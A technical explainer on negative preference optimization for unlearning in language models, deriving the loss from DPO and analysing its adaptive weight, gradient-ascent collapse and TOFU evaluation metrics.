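# Negative Preference Optimization: The Objective and the Bounded-Loss Argument Against Collapse

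## Why does gradient ascent ruin a model it is meant to edit?

Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a loss function for machine unlearning, the task of removing the influence of particular training examples from a trained model. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) proposed it for large language models in *Negative Preference Optimization*. It is a small change to gradient ascent, an older and simpler method that tends to ruin the whole model while removing the unwanted material.

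Language models memorise parts of their training text, including private details and copyrighted passages. Laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation let people demand deletion of their personal data. The straightforward way to comply is to delete the records and retrain the model, but retraining a large model for every request costs far too much. Researchers therefore look for ways to edit the trained model with a short round of further training.

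### What the editing should achieve

The forget set contains the training examples whose influence unlearning should remove. Each example pairs a prompt x with an answer y. The rest of the training data is the retain set, on which the model should still perform well. Unlearning starts from the reference model, π_ref, which was trained on both sets. The ideal result is the retrained model, which is trained from scratch on only the retain set.

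Under this standard, an unlearned model should not rule out the true answer. A model that never read about a certain novelist will still give the true answer to "what genre does she write in?" some probability by guessing. An unlearned model that treats that answer as nearly impossible therefore also fails the standard, by making the probability too low.

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

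log π_θ(y|x) = Σ_i log π_θ(y_i | x, y_1 … y_{i−1})

Here θ stands for the model's parameters. This quantity is the log-likelihood of the answer, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If a model gives each token of a 20-token answer a probability of 0.9, the log-likelihood is about −2.1 nats.

Ordinary training raises the log-likelihood of the training answers. Gradient ascent (GA) lowers it on the forget set, by minimising the loss

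L_GA(θ) = mean over the forget set of log π_θ(y|x)

The procedure is called gradient ascent because it increases the ordinary prediction loss instead of decreasing it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, rejects the intuition that this should undo training, on the grounds that training is non-convex and path-dependent. Each original update depended on the parameters at the time, so gradient ascent from the finished model doesn't retrace the steps that produced it.

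### A loss with no floor

L_GA cannot exceed zero, because a probability cannot exceed 1, but it has no lower bound, because log p goes to minus infinity as p goes to zero. The 20-token answer from before has a log-likelihood of −2.1 at a probability of 0.9 per token, −92 at 0.01 per token, and −276 at one in a million. In practice, the model will never produce the answer in either of the last two cases. Yet the loss falls by 184 nats between them, about twice as much as it fell between the first two, when the model was still forgetting the answer.

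Some implementations, including the one in *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), divide the sum by the length of the answer. This rescales the loss but does not give it a lower bound.

*Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out that training can keep lowering this loss in two ways. It can lower the logit of the target token (the raw score that the model turns into a probability), or it can raise the logits of other tokens until the target's probability approaches zero. The second way looks especially harmful because the model uses those other tokens to write everything else.

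### A gradient that does not fade

A missing floor means that the optimiser has no natural place to stop. It doesn't settle how fast the parameters run off, and for that one needs the gradient. Zhang and colleagues work it out on a toy model, a linear classifier with K possible labels. Each label k has a weight vector θ_k, and the classifier gives an input x the score θ_k·x for that label. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities, p_k = exp(θ_k·x) / Σ_j exp(θ_j·x). Let l be the true label of an example in the forget set and p its predicted probability. Then

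log p = θ_l·x − log Σ_j exp(θ_j·x)

The first term of the GA loss has gradient x with respect to θ_l and the second has gradient −p·x, so the loss gradient for that label's weights is (1 − p)x.

While the classifier has the label well memorised, at p = 0.99 say, the gradient is only 0.01x. At p = 0.5 it is half of x. At p = 0.01 it is 0.99x, and from there on it is x for all practical purposes. With a learning rate η, every further step subtracts about ηx from the weights, however thoroughly the label has gone. After t such steps the weights have moved by roughly ηt·x, a distance that grows in proportion to the number of steps. (Zhang and colleagues also prove linear growth of this kind for logistic regression.)

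Ordinary training and gradient ascent both scale their updates by the factor (1 − p), with opposite signs. In ordinary training, p rises, so the updates shrink toward zero as p approaches 1. Gradient ascent lowers p, so its updates start small and grow to full size as p approaches 0, when the model has nothing left to forget.

The weights of the other labels also change. The same differentiation gives −p_k·x for each label k other than l, so a step adds ηp_k·x to its weights. The wrong label with the highest probability gets the largest increase. This should leave the classifier assigning very high probability to an arbitrary label. *Unlearners Can Lie* describes this effect in language models, where the entropy (the spread of the probabilities) of the first answer token drops sharply after this type of unlearning.

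The last layer of a language model is a linear softmax classifier, like the toy classifier. Its labels are the vocabulary, and its x is the network's internal representation of the preceding text. The formula holds exactly for this layer if that representation stays fixed. In practice, gradient ascent also updates the earlier layers, which changes the representation, and the algebra no longer gives a simple answer.

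In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured the harm that gradient ascent does in a full network. At each step they took the dot product of the gradient of the unlearning loss and the gradient of the ordinary loss on some set of data. A negative value means that the update harms performance on those data. They ran gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B for about 60 steps. The harm to the data that the model should have kept tracked the harm to the forget set in size and timing, with the worst of it between steps 20 and 40. The early layers suffered most. Later in the run, the values sank towards zero in most layers but not in the output layer. The paper attributes this to the output layer rescaling itself to lower an unbounded loss, which fits the toy calculation fairly well.

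The same paper explains the excess slightly differently. The gradient of log p equals 1/p times the gradient of p, so gradient ascent gives more and more weight to tokens the model has already unlearned. The two explanations agree. In the softmax classifier, the gradient of p is p(1 − p)x, which shrinks as p approaches zero, but the factor 1/p cancels the p and leaves (1 − p)x. Wang and colleagues therefore try multiplying each token's term by a power of its probability, so that the term again shrinks as p approaches zero.

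Other losses include their own stopping condition. *BLADE* (2026) trains the model towards uncertainty on the forget set and clamps the loss to a fixed range, so the gradient is exactly zero once the next-token distribution is uncertain enough.

### Adding the retain set

The obvious remedy is to train on the retain set at the same time. The retain loss (RT) is the ordinary prediction loss on those examples:

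L_RT(θ) = −(mean over the retain set of log π_θ(y|x))

The combined objective GA+RT, which other papers call gradient difference or GradDiff, minimises L_GA + L_RT. Maini and colleagues draw one random retain example for every forget example, to keep computation proportional to the size of the forget set. They also test a variant that penalises the current model when its output distributions on the retain data differ from the original model's, as measured by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence.

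The retain term helps. Maini and colleagues found that methods with access to retain data did better than gradient ascent alone. But the retain loss cannot go below zero, while the GA term can decrease without limit. If the network can fit the retain set while driving the probability of the forget answers towards zero, the sum of the two terms can also decrease without limit. The retain term also counteracts only damage that raises the loss on its samples, so it gives little protection to abilities far from those samples. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, for instance, a GradDiff model fell from 99 percent to zero on an instruction-following test.

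### TOFU and its two scores

Distinguishing a model that has collapsed from one that has only forgotten requires a measure of each. Most work on NPO takes both measures from TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, which Maini and colleagues built. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for the field.

TOFU contains 200 invented authors, each with 20 question-answer pairs that GPT-4 wrote from assigned attributes such as birthplace and genre. Because the authors are invented, they cannot have appeared in a model's earlier training data. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs and then try to make it forget 1, 5 or 10 percent of the authors (40, 200 or 400 pairs), in tasks called Forget01, Forget05 and Forget10. Producing the retrained model takes little compute here, since it only requires fine-tuning the same base model on the remaining authors.

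Both scores rely on the truth ratio. For each question, the benchmark supplies a paraphrase of the correct answer and five wrong answers in the same format. For example, if an author writes historical fiction, a wrong answer might give the genre as romance. The truth ratio is the average probability of the wrong answers divided by the probability of the correct paraphrase, after an adjustment for length. A low ratio means that the model still assigns a higher probability to the correct paraphrase than to the wrong answers on average.

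Model utility measures how well the model preserves what it should keep, using questions about the retained fictitious authors, real authors, and general facts about the world. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) lists 400, 100 and 117 questions in these three sets. For each set, the benchmark records the probability of the correct answer, the overlap between the generated text and the correct answer (ROUGE), and a truth ratio rescaled so that higher is better. Utility is the harmonic mean of these nine numbers, so a single very low score pulls it down sharply. Eight scores of 0.8 and one of 0.01 give about 0.08, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.71.

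Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test that compares the unlearned model with the retrained one. The evaluator computes the truth ratio of every forget-set question under both models, and the test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Zhang and colleagues count a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting, because the test then finds no significant difference between the models. A model that has had no unlearning scores around 10⁻¹⁹ on the 10 percent task.

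This score penalizes overshooting as well as undershooting, because a model that rates the truth far below the wrong answers differs from the retrained model as clearly as one that has forgotten nothing. The score also gets stricter as the forget set grows. By the usual approximation, a model with 40 questions fails only if the gap between the distributions is about 0.30 or more, while a gap of about 0.11 is enough with 300 questions, so a pass on Forget01 is weaker evidence than a pass on Forget10.

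### Catastrophic collapse

Zhang and colleagues ran gradient ascent alone on Forget05 for ten epochs (passes through the forget set) and called the result catastrophic collapse. Model utility quickly dropped to zero. Forget quality improved very briefly, then dropped as well. The output distribution moved rapidly away from the reference model's, and the text turned to gibberish.

Forget quality improves briefly because the reference model starts out giving the true answers too much probability. As that probability falls, the distribution of truth ratios approaches the retrained model's and then moves past it. The loss does not indicate when the two distributions are closest, and by that point the updates are near full size. On Forget01, forget quality peaked at the sixth gradient step. Zhang and colleagues report that the right time to stop varies from case to case without a discernible pattern.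 Outside a benchmark, nobody would have the retrained model needed to measure forget quality.

*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes severely repeated tokens as the characteristic output of gradient ascent. Maini and colleagues show an example from the variant with the KL penalty. After two epochs, its answer to a question about a fictitious author's career starts sensibly but ends in "running running running". They saw gibberish on all four of their question sets, even from methods that used retain data.

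Later work found the same behaviour in other models. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, report that utility collapses within tens of steps. *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026) tested whether Qwen-7B could still reproduce planted strings, in its answers or in its visible reasoning. After a short run of gradient ascent, it reproduced them at a rate of about 0.87. After longer runs, it failed all 360 probes. The paper treats this result as uninformative rather than as evidence of forgetting, because a collapsed model fails every probe whatever its weights still contain. The cyber-defence survey cites findings that ascent raises the loss on the forget set while leaving the internal representations largely intact, so the weights may still contain much of what the model was meant to forget.

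In *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, however, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) argue that careful tuning makes some variants of gradient ascent competitive with newer methods, so part of the method's bad reputation may come from runs that were too long or too aggressive. Zhang and colleagues think some divergence is probably unavoidable in any attempt to reverse training, and they set out to slow it down.

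## How is NPO obtained from direct preference optimization?

Zhang and colleagues took their slower loss from preference optimization, which trains language models on human judgements about which of two answers is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the popular method of the same name (DPO). NPO keeps only the part of the DPO loss that makes bad answers less likely.

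### From preferences to a loss

Each example for DPO consists of a prompt x, a winning answer y_w and a losing answer y_l, where a person has compared the two answers and picked the winner. Learning from such choices requires a model of how people make them. The usual one, the Bradley-Terry model, assumes that every answer has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and that the probability of preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is

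p(y_1 beats y_2 | x) = e^{r(x,y_1)} / (e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}) = σ(r(x,y_1) − r(x,y_2))

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^{−t}) is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 at t = 0. Two answers with equal rewards are each preferred half the time, and an answer whose reward is higher by 2 is preferred about 88 percent of the time. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it.

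Before DPO, the standard approach was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fitted a separate reward model to the comparisons and then trained the language model to maximise, for each prompt,

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π_θ(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

The expectation runs over the model's own answers. The KL term penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, and the positive constant β sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution, which was known before DPO:

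π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^{r(x,y)/β} / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) e^{r(x,y)/β}

The best model thus reweights the reference model's answers by their exponentiated rewards, and the normalizing term Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check the solution, take its logarithm and rearrange:

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Substituting this into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β KL(π_θ ‖ π*). Training cannot change Z(x), and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π_θ equals π*.

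Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which makes it far too expensive to compute for a language model. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that they didn't need it. They put the model in training, π_θ, in the place of π* and called β log(π_θ/π_ref) the implicit reward. The logarithm is the log-ratio R, which is zero at the start and negative once the answer has become less likely. An answer that training has made e²⁰ times less likely has R = −20 and, at β = 0.1, an implicit reward of −2. Both answers in a comparison belong to the same prompt, so they share the same Z(x), and it drops out of the difference:

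r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) = [βR_w + β log Z(x)] − [βR_l + β log Z(x)] = βR_w − βR_l

Inserting this into the Bradley-Terry model and maximising the log-probability of the choices that people made gives the DPO loss:

L_DPO(θ) = −(mean over the comparisons of log σ(βR_w − βR_l))

The developer now needs neither a reward model nor any sampling during training.

### Deleting the winner

A forget set contains answers that the model should stop giving, but nothing in it specifies what the model should give instead. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat each forget example as a losing answer with no winner. (They also ran ordinary DPO as a baseline, with "I don't know" as the winning answer.)

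They write the DPO loss with an extra factor of 1/β in front, so one comparison contributes

−(1/β) log σ(βR_w − βR_l)

Deleting the winner's term, and writing R for the log-ratio of the forget answer, leaves

−(1/β) log σ(−βR)

By the definition of the sigmoid, σ(−t) = 1/(1 + e^t), and therefore −log σ(−t) = log(1 + e^t). The expression becomes

(1/β) log(1 + e^{βR})

Doubling it and averaging over the forget set gives the NPO loss:

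L_NPO(θ) = −(2/β) · mean of log σ(−βR) = (2/β) · mean of log(1 + e^{βR})

Papers often write e^{βR} as (π_θ/π_ref)^β, which is the same thing.

The factor of 2 makes the first NPO gradient equal to the first GA gradient. The derivative of (1/β) log(1 + e^{βR}) with respect to R is σ(βR), which equals 1/2 at the start, where R = 0. The GA loss of one example is log π_θ(y|x), which differs from R only by a constant, so its derivative with respect to R is 1. With neither the 2 nor the 1/β, the first NPO gradient at β = 0.1 would be a twentieth of GA's. This would hardly matter when training on the NPO loss alone, because AdamW, the optimiser that Zhang and colleagues use, is insensitive to the overall scale of a loss. It does matter in NPO+RT, where the scale sets the weight of the NPO term relative to the retain loss.

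The 1 inside the logarithm keeps the logarithm, and so the loss, from falling below zero. Without it, the loss of one example would be (2/β) · βR = 2R, which is twice the GA loss up to a constant and has no lower bound. For the earlier 20-token answer, at β = 0.1, the NPO loss starts at 20 log 2, or about 13.9, and has fallen to about 0.002 by the time the log-likelihood has dropped from −2.1 to −92. Any further drop in the log-likelihood can lower the loss by at most another 0.002.

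### What the deletion costs

Deleting βR_w has the same effect as fixing R_w at zero, so NPO is DPO against an imaginary winner whose probability never changes. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. It therefore falls if the winner becomes more likely while the loser's probability stays the same, or if both become less likely but the loser's probability drops by a larger factor. The NPO loss of an example, however, can fall only if R falls.

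Zero is a reasonable guess for the log-ratio of the missing preferred answer. Suppose the reference model gives the forget answer probability p, and unlearning redistributes all of it among the other answers in proportion to their existing probabilities. Each of those answers then has a log-ratio of −log(1 − p). For a 20-token forget answer with probability 0.9 per token, p is about 0.12 and the log-ratio is about 0.13 nats, which is negligible next to an R of −20. Even at p = 0.99, it would be only 4.6 nats.

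DPO can ignore β log Z(x) because the term appears twice, with opposite signs. NPO has only one answer, with reward βR + β log Z(x), so the normalizing term does not cancel. Deriving NPO from the Bradley-Terry model therefore requires assuming that, for every prompt, another answer with a reward of exactly β log Z(x) was preferred to the forget answer. Rafailov and colleagues describe the normalizing term as the soft value function of the reference model, roughly the average reward of its answers with extra weight on the good ones. On this reading, a typical answer from the reference model was preferred to the forget answer. But nobody made that comparison, and it would be strange in unlearning, where the reference model's typical answer to a forget prompt may well be the memorised answer or something close to it.

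Rafailov and colleagues prove that, among all rewards that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt, there is one with Z(x) = 1 for every prompt. Choosing that reward would remove Z(x), but in a loss with one answer the choice changes the result, because the shift in reward stays inside the sigmoid. In DPO the choice has no effect, because shifting both rewards for a prompt by the same amount leaves the preference unchanged. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves the closely related result that two reward functions can produce the same preferences and the same optimal model and still assign different values to an answer, if the point of comparison stays fixed.

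NPO is an analogy with DPO, and DPO's reward-maximization argument does not carry over to it. Wang and colleagues describe NPO as taking the dispreferred part of DPO and "heuristically employing it" for unlearning.

Unlike DPO, NPO has no guarantee that its ideal solution is the model that best trades reward against distance from the reference model, and β is no longer the strength of a penalty on distance. The labels make this worse. When people disagree about two answers, the Bradley-Terry model fits their choices with a finite gap in reward, which is about 2 if 88 percent prefer the winner. A forget answer loses every time, so the best gap is infinite. The NPO loss therefore approaches its minimum only as the probability of the forget answer approaches zero, although a retrained model would still give that answer some probability.

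A loss doesn't need a derivation to be useful, and gradient ascent has no reward-maximization argument behind it either. One can still differentiate NPO to see what its updates do, and Wang and colleagues judge it by the same gradient dot products they applied to gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues argue for NPO from its lower bound and its gradient, neither of which depends on the Bradley-Terry model. Some evidence also supports the form NPO inherits from DPO. The DPO gradient weights each example, giving less weight to pairs the model already ranks correctly, and Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without this weight can make the model degenerate. NPO keeps the weight, with R_w set to zero.

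### Other replacements for the winner

Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) derived the same one-sided loss at about the same time in *Negating Negatives*, while working on a different problem. They wanted to make chat models less harmful using only answers that people had marked as bad, because they found that the answers marked as good in existing datasets were often toxic too. Dropping the winning answer from DPO gave them log(1 + (π_θ/π_ref)^β), which is NPO without the factor 2/β. They rejected this loss because, they argued, it only minimises the probability of the bad answer and so faces "catastrophic unlearning".

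Their alternative, distributional dispreference optimization (D²O), fills the winner's place with answers that the model generates itself. For each prompt it takes K such answers with log-ratios R_1 to R_K and minimises

L_D²O(θ) = −(mean of log σ((β/K) Σ_i R_i − αR))

The general method allows different reference models for the generated and the bad answers. In their experiments, Duan and colleagues used the original model for both, with K = 11 and α = β = 0.1. The normalizing term cancels again in that setting because all the answers belong to the same prompt and the two sides have equal weight.

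An ablation tested the one-sided loss on Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned model. Separate reward models scored the outputs, and GPT-4 judged how often each trained model beat the original.

| Model | Harmfulness (lower is better) | Helpfulness (higher is better) | General quality (higher is better) | Win rate against original (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Alpaca | 1.36 | −11.86 | −2.77 | – |
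| Gradient ascent | 1.21 | −12.01 | −2.73 | 20.13 |
| One-sided loss | −0.91 | −13.49 | −2.03 | 34.32 |
| D²O | −4.27 | −13.17 | −1.37 | 61.82 |

The one-sided loss does worse than D²O on every measure, so the generated answers clearly help. But its results don't look like a collapse. It made the model less harmful than the original and raised its general quality score, while reducing helpfulness only slightly more than D²O did. The gradient ascent run, which Duan and colleagues also describe as catastrophic unlearning, seems to have barely changed the model. Its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, was 38.63, compared with 38.61 for the original.

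D²O also depends on good replacement answers. Duan and colleagues prompted the model with additional instructions, some of them moral, so that its samples would be varied and fairly harmless. Without those instructions, harmfulness only fell to 1.09. This dependence would be a problem in unlearning, because the model's own answers to a forget prompt are likely to repeat the memorised material until training has removed it.

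Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), the method of Ethayarajh and colleagues, needs only a label on each answer, desirable or undesirable. It borrows from prospect theory, in which people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to some reference point. For an undesirable answer with unit weight, the original loss is

1 − σ(β(z_0 − R)), with z_0 = KL(π_θ(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

The reference point z_0 is the average log-ratio of the answers that the current model would give to the prompt. Zhang and colleagues used a slightly different version in their experiments, with a logarithm as in NPO:

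L_KTO(θ) = −(2/β) · mean over the forget set of log σ(z_ref − βR)

z_ref = mean over the forget prompts of β KL(π_θ(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

Setting z_ref to zero in the KTO loss gives NPO exactly. The two losses also agree at the start of unlearning, when the model has not yet changed and the KL divergence is zero. Later z_ref becomes positive, and for a given R the KTO loss is closer to its lower bound than the NPO loss is. An exact reference point for each prompt would cancel the normalizing term, because the reference point is an average over answers to that prompt, but a single z_ref for all prompts can cancel the term only on average.

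Computing the KL divergence exactly would require sampling from the model throughout training, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead pair each prompt in a batch with an answer to a different prompt, average the log-ratios, and replace a negative average with zero. Zhang and colleagues average the log-ratios of "I don't know" answers to the forget questions. These answers are a rather crude sample of what the model would write.

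It is unclear whether finding a better reference point than zero is worth the effort in unlearning. When Ethayarajh and colleagues removed z_0 from KTO, the aligned model's score fell by 4.0 points on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, and by 3.6 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. Replacing σ with log σ lowered the scores more, by 11.0 and 9.4 points. NPO omits z_0 and uses log σ, but the models in these experiments were also trained on desirable answers and tested on general ability, so the results are only indirect evidence about forgetting. The same paper recommends setting z_0 to zero when the reference model has already been trained on the desirable answers. Zhang and colleagues found that only the NPO variants, and not KTO with its estimated reference point, reached a forget quality above 0.05 on TOFU's Forget05 task.

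*Distribution Preference Optimization* restores the positive signal that NPO lacks by comparing distributions over the next token instead of whole answers. The paper argues that the missing signal limits NPO, that stock replies such as "I don't know" often cause forgetting elsewhere, and that writing better replacement answers takes specialist knowledge. The method builds both distributions from the model's own output. It suppresses the logits of the model's most confident tokens to get the preferred distribution and amplifies them to get the dispreferred one. Nobody has to write a replacement answer, because the vocabulary already contains every possible alternative token. The paper reports a forget quality of 0.86 on Forget10, against 0.45 for the best competing method.

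## How does NPO weaken its own updates as an answer becomes less likely?

For each forget example, the gradient of the NPO loss is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight. This weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the model forgets the example.

### The adaptive weight

For one example, the loss is (2/β) log(1 + e^{βR}). Its derivative with respect to the log-ratio R is

(2/β) · βe^{βR} / (1 + e^{βR}) = 2σ(βR)

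The reference model stays fixed, so only the log π_θ(y|x) part of R depends on θ, and the gradient of R equals the gradient of log π_θ(y|x). By the chain rule,

∇L_NPO(θ) = mean over the forget set of W · ∇log π_θ(y|x)

W = 2σ(βR) = 2π_θ(y|x)^β / (π_θ(y|x)^β + π_ref(y|x)^β)

The GA gradient is the same expression with W = 1 for every example. The reference model therefore affects how hard NPO pushes on an example, but not the direction of the push. Zhang and colleagues call W an adaptive smoothing weight. (In the proof of their theorem they write it without the factor of 2, which only changes the constants.)

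The sigmoid lies strictly between 0 and 1, so W lies between 0 and 2. W equals 1 at the start, where R = 0, and falls toward 0 as the answer becomes less likely. It rises above 1 if the answer becomes more likely than it was before unlearning, which can happen when a step on other examples raises its probability. NPO then gives the answer's gradient more weight than gradient ascent would.

For a well-memorised answer, the weight W can rise only slightly above 1. The answer's probability cannot exceed 1, so R cannot exceed −log π_ref(y|x). For the earlier 20-token answer, with a probability of 0.9 per token, this limits R to 2.1 nats and, at β = 0.1, W to about 1.1. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) accordingly describes the weight as typically less than 1.

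The table follows the same answer at β = 0.1, assuming that all 20 tokens become less likely at the same rate.

| Log-ratio R (nats) | Probability per token | GA weight | NPO weight W | NPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 13.9 |
| −10 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.54 | 6.3 |
| −20 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.24 | 2.5 |
| −50 | 0.07 | 1 | 0.013 | 0.13 |
| −100 | 0.006 | 1 | 0.00009 | 0.0009 |

In the third row, βR = −2 and e^{−2} ≈ 0.135, so W = 2 × 0.135 / 1.135 ≈ 0.24 and the loss is 20 × log 1.135 ≈ 2.5. In the last two rows, e^{βR} is so small that W is close to 2e^{βR} and the loss is close to (2/β)e^{βR}, so each further 10-nat drop in R divides both by about 2.7.

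The size of an update also depends on the gradient that W multiplies. As in the toy classifier, the derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − p, which grows as p falls. Going down the table, gradient ascent pushes on each token's logit with a strength of 0.10, 0.45, 0.67, 0.93 and 0.99. Multiplying these values by W gives NPO's strengths of 0.10, 0.24, 0.16, 0.012 and 0.00009. NPO's push starts as gentle as gradient ascent's, is strongest when the answer is partly forgotten, and then weakens toward zero.

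Wang and colleagues saw this fading in a full network when they ran NPO on TOFU. The average weight dropped rapidly from 1 toward 0. The gradient dot products settled much sooner and stayed smaller than under gradient ascent. They were negligible for the output layer, which gradient ascent was still changing late in the run.

### A lower bound that the loss never reaches

The NPO loss would reach its lower bound of 0 only if the answer had zero probability. A softmax over finite logits gives every token a nonzero probability, so no finite parameters reach this bound.

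If the network can keep making all the forget answers less likely together, it can always lower the NPO loss further, so no finite setting of the weights minimises it. A forget set that contained both "yes" and "no" as answers to the same question could be an exception, since lowering one probability tends to raise the other. Gradient ascent also lacks a finite minimum, but under NPO the loss has far less room left to fall.

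As an answer becomes less likely, NPO's updates shrink but don't reach zero. Zhang and colleagues' theorem describes how fast the parameters still move as this happens. *BLADE* instead uses a clamp that makes the gradient exactly zero past a certain point.

The weight W doesn't show where updates should stop either, because its formula contains the current and reference models but not the retrained model that unlearning should imitate. If the retrained model's log-ratio for an answer is −20, W is still 0.24 when NPO reaches that value, so the updates continue past it. If the log-ratio is −100, the updates have nearly stopped by the time NPO is halfway there.

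Adding the retain loss can make training settle. Forget and retain examples share wording, so lowering the probability of a forget answer can raise the retain loss, and the retain gradient then raises the probability of the shared tokens. As W shrinks, the forget gradient weakens until the retain gradient can balance it. Yin and colleagues found that about 44 percent of the distinct word pairs in TOFU's Forget10 questions and answers also occur in the retain set. They argue that this overlap makes training settle before the forget answers become as unlikely as they are under the retrained model.

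The margin used to measure this is the log-probability of the correct token minus that of its strongest competitor, taken where the model is most uncertain about the answer. The table gives the average margin on Forget10 for three sizes of Llama-3.

| Model size (parameters) | After NPO with a retain loss | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | −2.0 | −4.0 |
| 3 billion | −1.6 | −4.2 |
| 8 billion | −2.4 | −4.9 |

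At all three sizes, NPO left the correct token closer to its competitor than retraining did. The measurement is fairly clear, but the explanation is less certain. Yin and colleagues' theorem assumes, without deriving it, that the retain loss keeps the odds of the correct token above some floor. A run that ended while W was small would also leave a gap like this, whether or not the two gradients had balanced.

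### One weight for the whole answer

R adds up the log-ratios of all the tokens in an answer, so W is a single number per answer:

W · ∇log π_θ(y|x) = W · Σ_i ∇log π_θ(y_i | x, y_1 … y_{i−1})

The same W multiplies the gradient of every token, both those that express the fact to be forgotten and those that only make the sentence grammatical.

Suppose that one token of the 20-token answer falls to a probability of 10⁻¹³ while the other 19 stay at 0.9. R is then about −30, and W is about 0.10 for the whole answer. If the other tokens contain a second fact that the model should forget, NPO's updates against that fact are now only about a tenth as strong as those of gradient ascent. Probabilities this low do occur. In the smallest models that Yin and colleagues unlearned, using several methods, the least likely answer tokens had probabilities between 10⁻¹³ and 10⁻⁵.

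The remaining push is also strongest where it is least needed. The factor 1 − p is almost 1 for the suppressed token and 0.1 for each of the others, so the suppressed token's logit gets nearly ten times the push of any other. Within an answer, NPO still pushes hardest on the tokens the model has already forgotten, just as gradient ascent does.

*CALIBURN* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with a question about the Harry Potter books. NPO spread its changes in probability over the whole answer, while the paper's own method, which weights each token separately, lowered the probability of revealing words such as "magical" more sharply. This is one example, chosen by the developers of a competing method.

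Wang and colleagues ran a broader comparison. Their token-wise NPO (TNPO) keeps the formula for W but applies it to each token separately:

W_i = 2p_i^β / (p_i^β + p_{ref,i}^β)

Here p_i and p_{ref,i} are the probabilities that the current model and the reference model give to token i. Suppressing a token now reduces only that token's weight. With a KL penalty on retain data for both methods, TNPO reached a model utility of 0.63 on Forget05 with Llama-2-7B, compared with 0.53 for NPO. On a measure of how much forget-set text the model still holds, TNPO scored 0.016 and NPO scored 0.076.

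TNPO's forget quality, however, was no better than that of a model with no unlearning. NPO also failed the 0.05 threshold but came much closer. Since forget quality penalises overshooting, TNPO probably made the true answers less likely than the retrained model does. Wang and colleagues still prefer TNPO for its higher utility, and they leave open which of the two measures is more trustworthy. The comparison suggests that token-level weights damage the rest of the model less, though the two methods also used different values of β (4 for TNPO and 0.5 for NPO).

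### How a batch shifts its effort

Each answer in a batch has its own W, so NPO can slow down on one while it continues with another. In a batch of four answers with log-ratios of 0, −10, −20 and −50, the weights at β = 0.1 add up to 1.79, and the answers receive 56, 30, 13 and less than 1 percent of that total, respectively. Under gradient ascent, each would receive 25 percent of the total weight.

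The factor 1 − p makes the contrast larger. If all four are versions of the 20-token answer in the table, gradient ascent pushes about nine times as hard on each token of the most forgotten answer as on each token of the untouched one. NPO instead pushes about eight times as hard on each token of the untouched answer.

*BalDRO* (2026) similarly argues that gradient ascent has no stopping criterion for individual examples, so it under-forgets some answers and over-forgets others. The paper describes NPO's reference model as a way to balance the two. W effectively gives each example a soft stopping criterion.

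The weight depends on how far an answer's log-likelihood has fallen since the start, which can differ from how much of the answer the model retains. Suppose two answers both have a log-likelihood of −42. One was well memorised and started at −2, so its R is −40 and its weight is 0.036. The other started at −32, so its R is −10 and its weight is 0.54. NPO weights the second answer's update fifteen times as heavily, although the model is equally unlikely to produce either answer. A long answer also reaches any given R with a smaller average drop per token than a short one.

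SimNPO, the alternative that Fan and colleagues propose, removes the reference model and divides the log-likelihood by the answer's length |y|. *LACUNA* (2026) gives the resulting weight as

2π_θ(y|x)^{β/|y|} / (1 + π_θ(y|x)^{β/|y|})

This weight depends only on how likely the answer is now. It can start below 1 for an answer that the model never memorised well, whereas NPO gives every example a weight of 1 at the first step.

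### One training step

A training step needs the log-likelihood of each forget answer under two models:

```
# x, y:      forget prompts and answers
# x_r, y_r:  retain prompts and answers (NPO+RT only)

logp_ref = sum over answer tokens of log π_ref(y_i | x, earlier tokens)
logp     = sum over answer tokens of log π_θ(y_i | x, earlier tokens)

R    = logp − logp_ref                        # one number per answer
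loss = mean( −(2/β) · logsigmoid(−β · R) )

if using the retain loss:
    logp_r = sum over answer tokens of log π_θ(y_r,i | x_r, earlier tokens)
    loss   = loss + λ · mean(−logp_r)

compute the gradient of loss with respect to θ
update θ with the optimiser
```

W does not appear in the code because automatic differentiation produces it from the loss. No gradient flows through logp_ref. The positive constant λ sets the strength of the retain loss, and the basic form of NPO+RT uses λ = 1.

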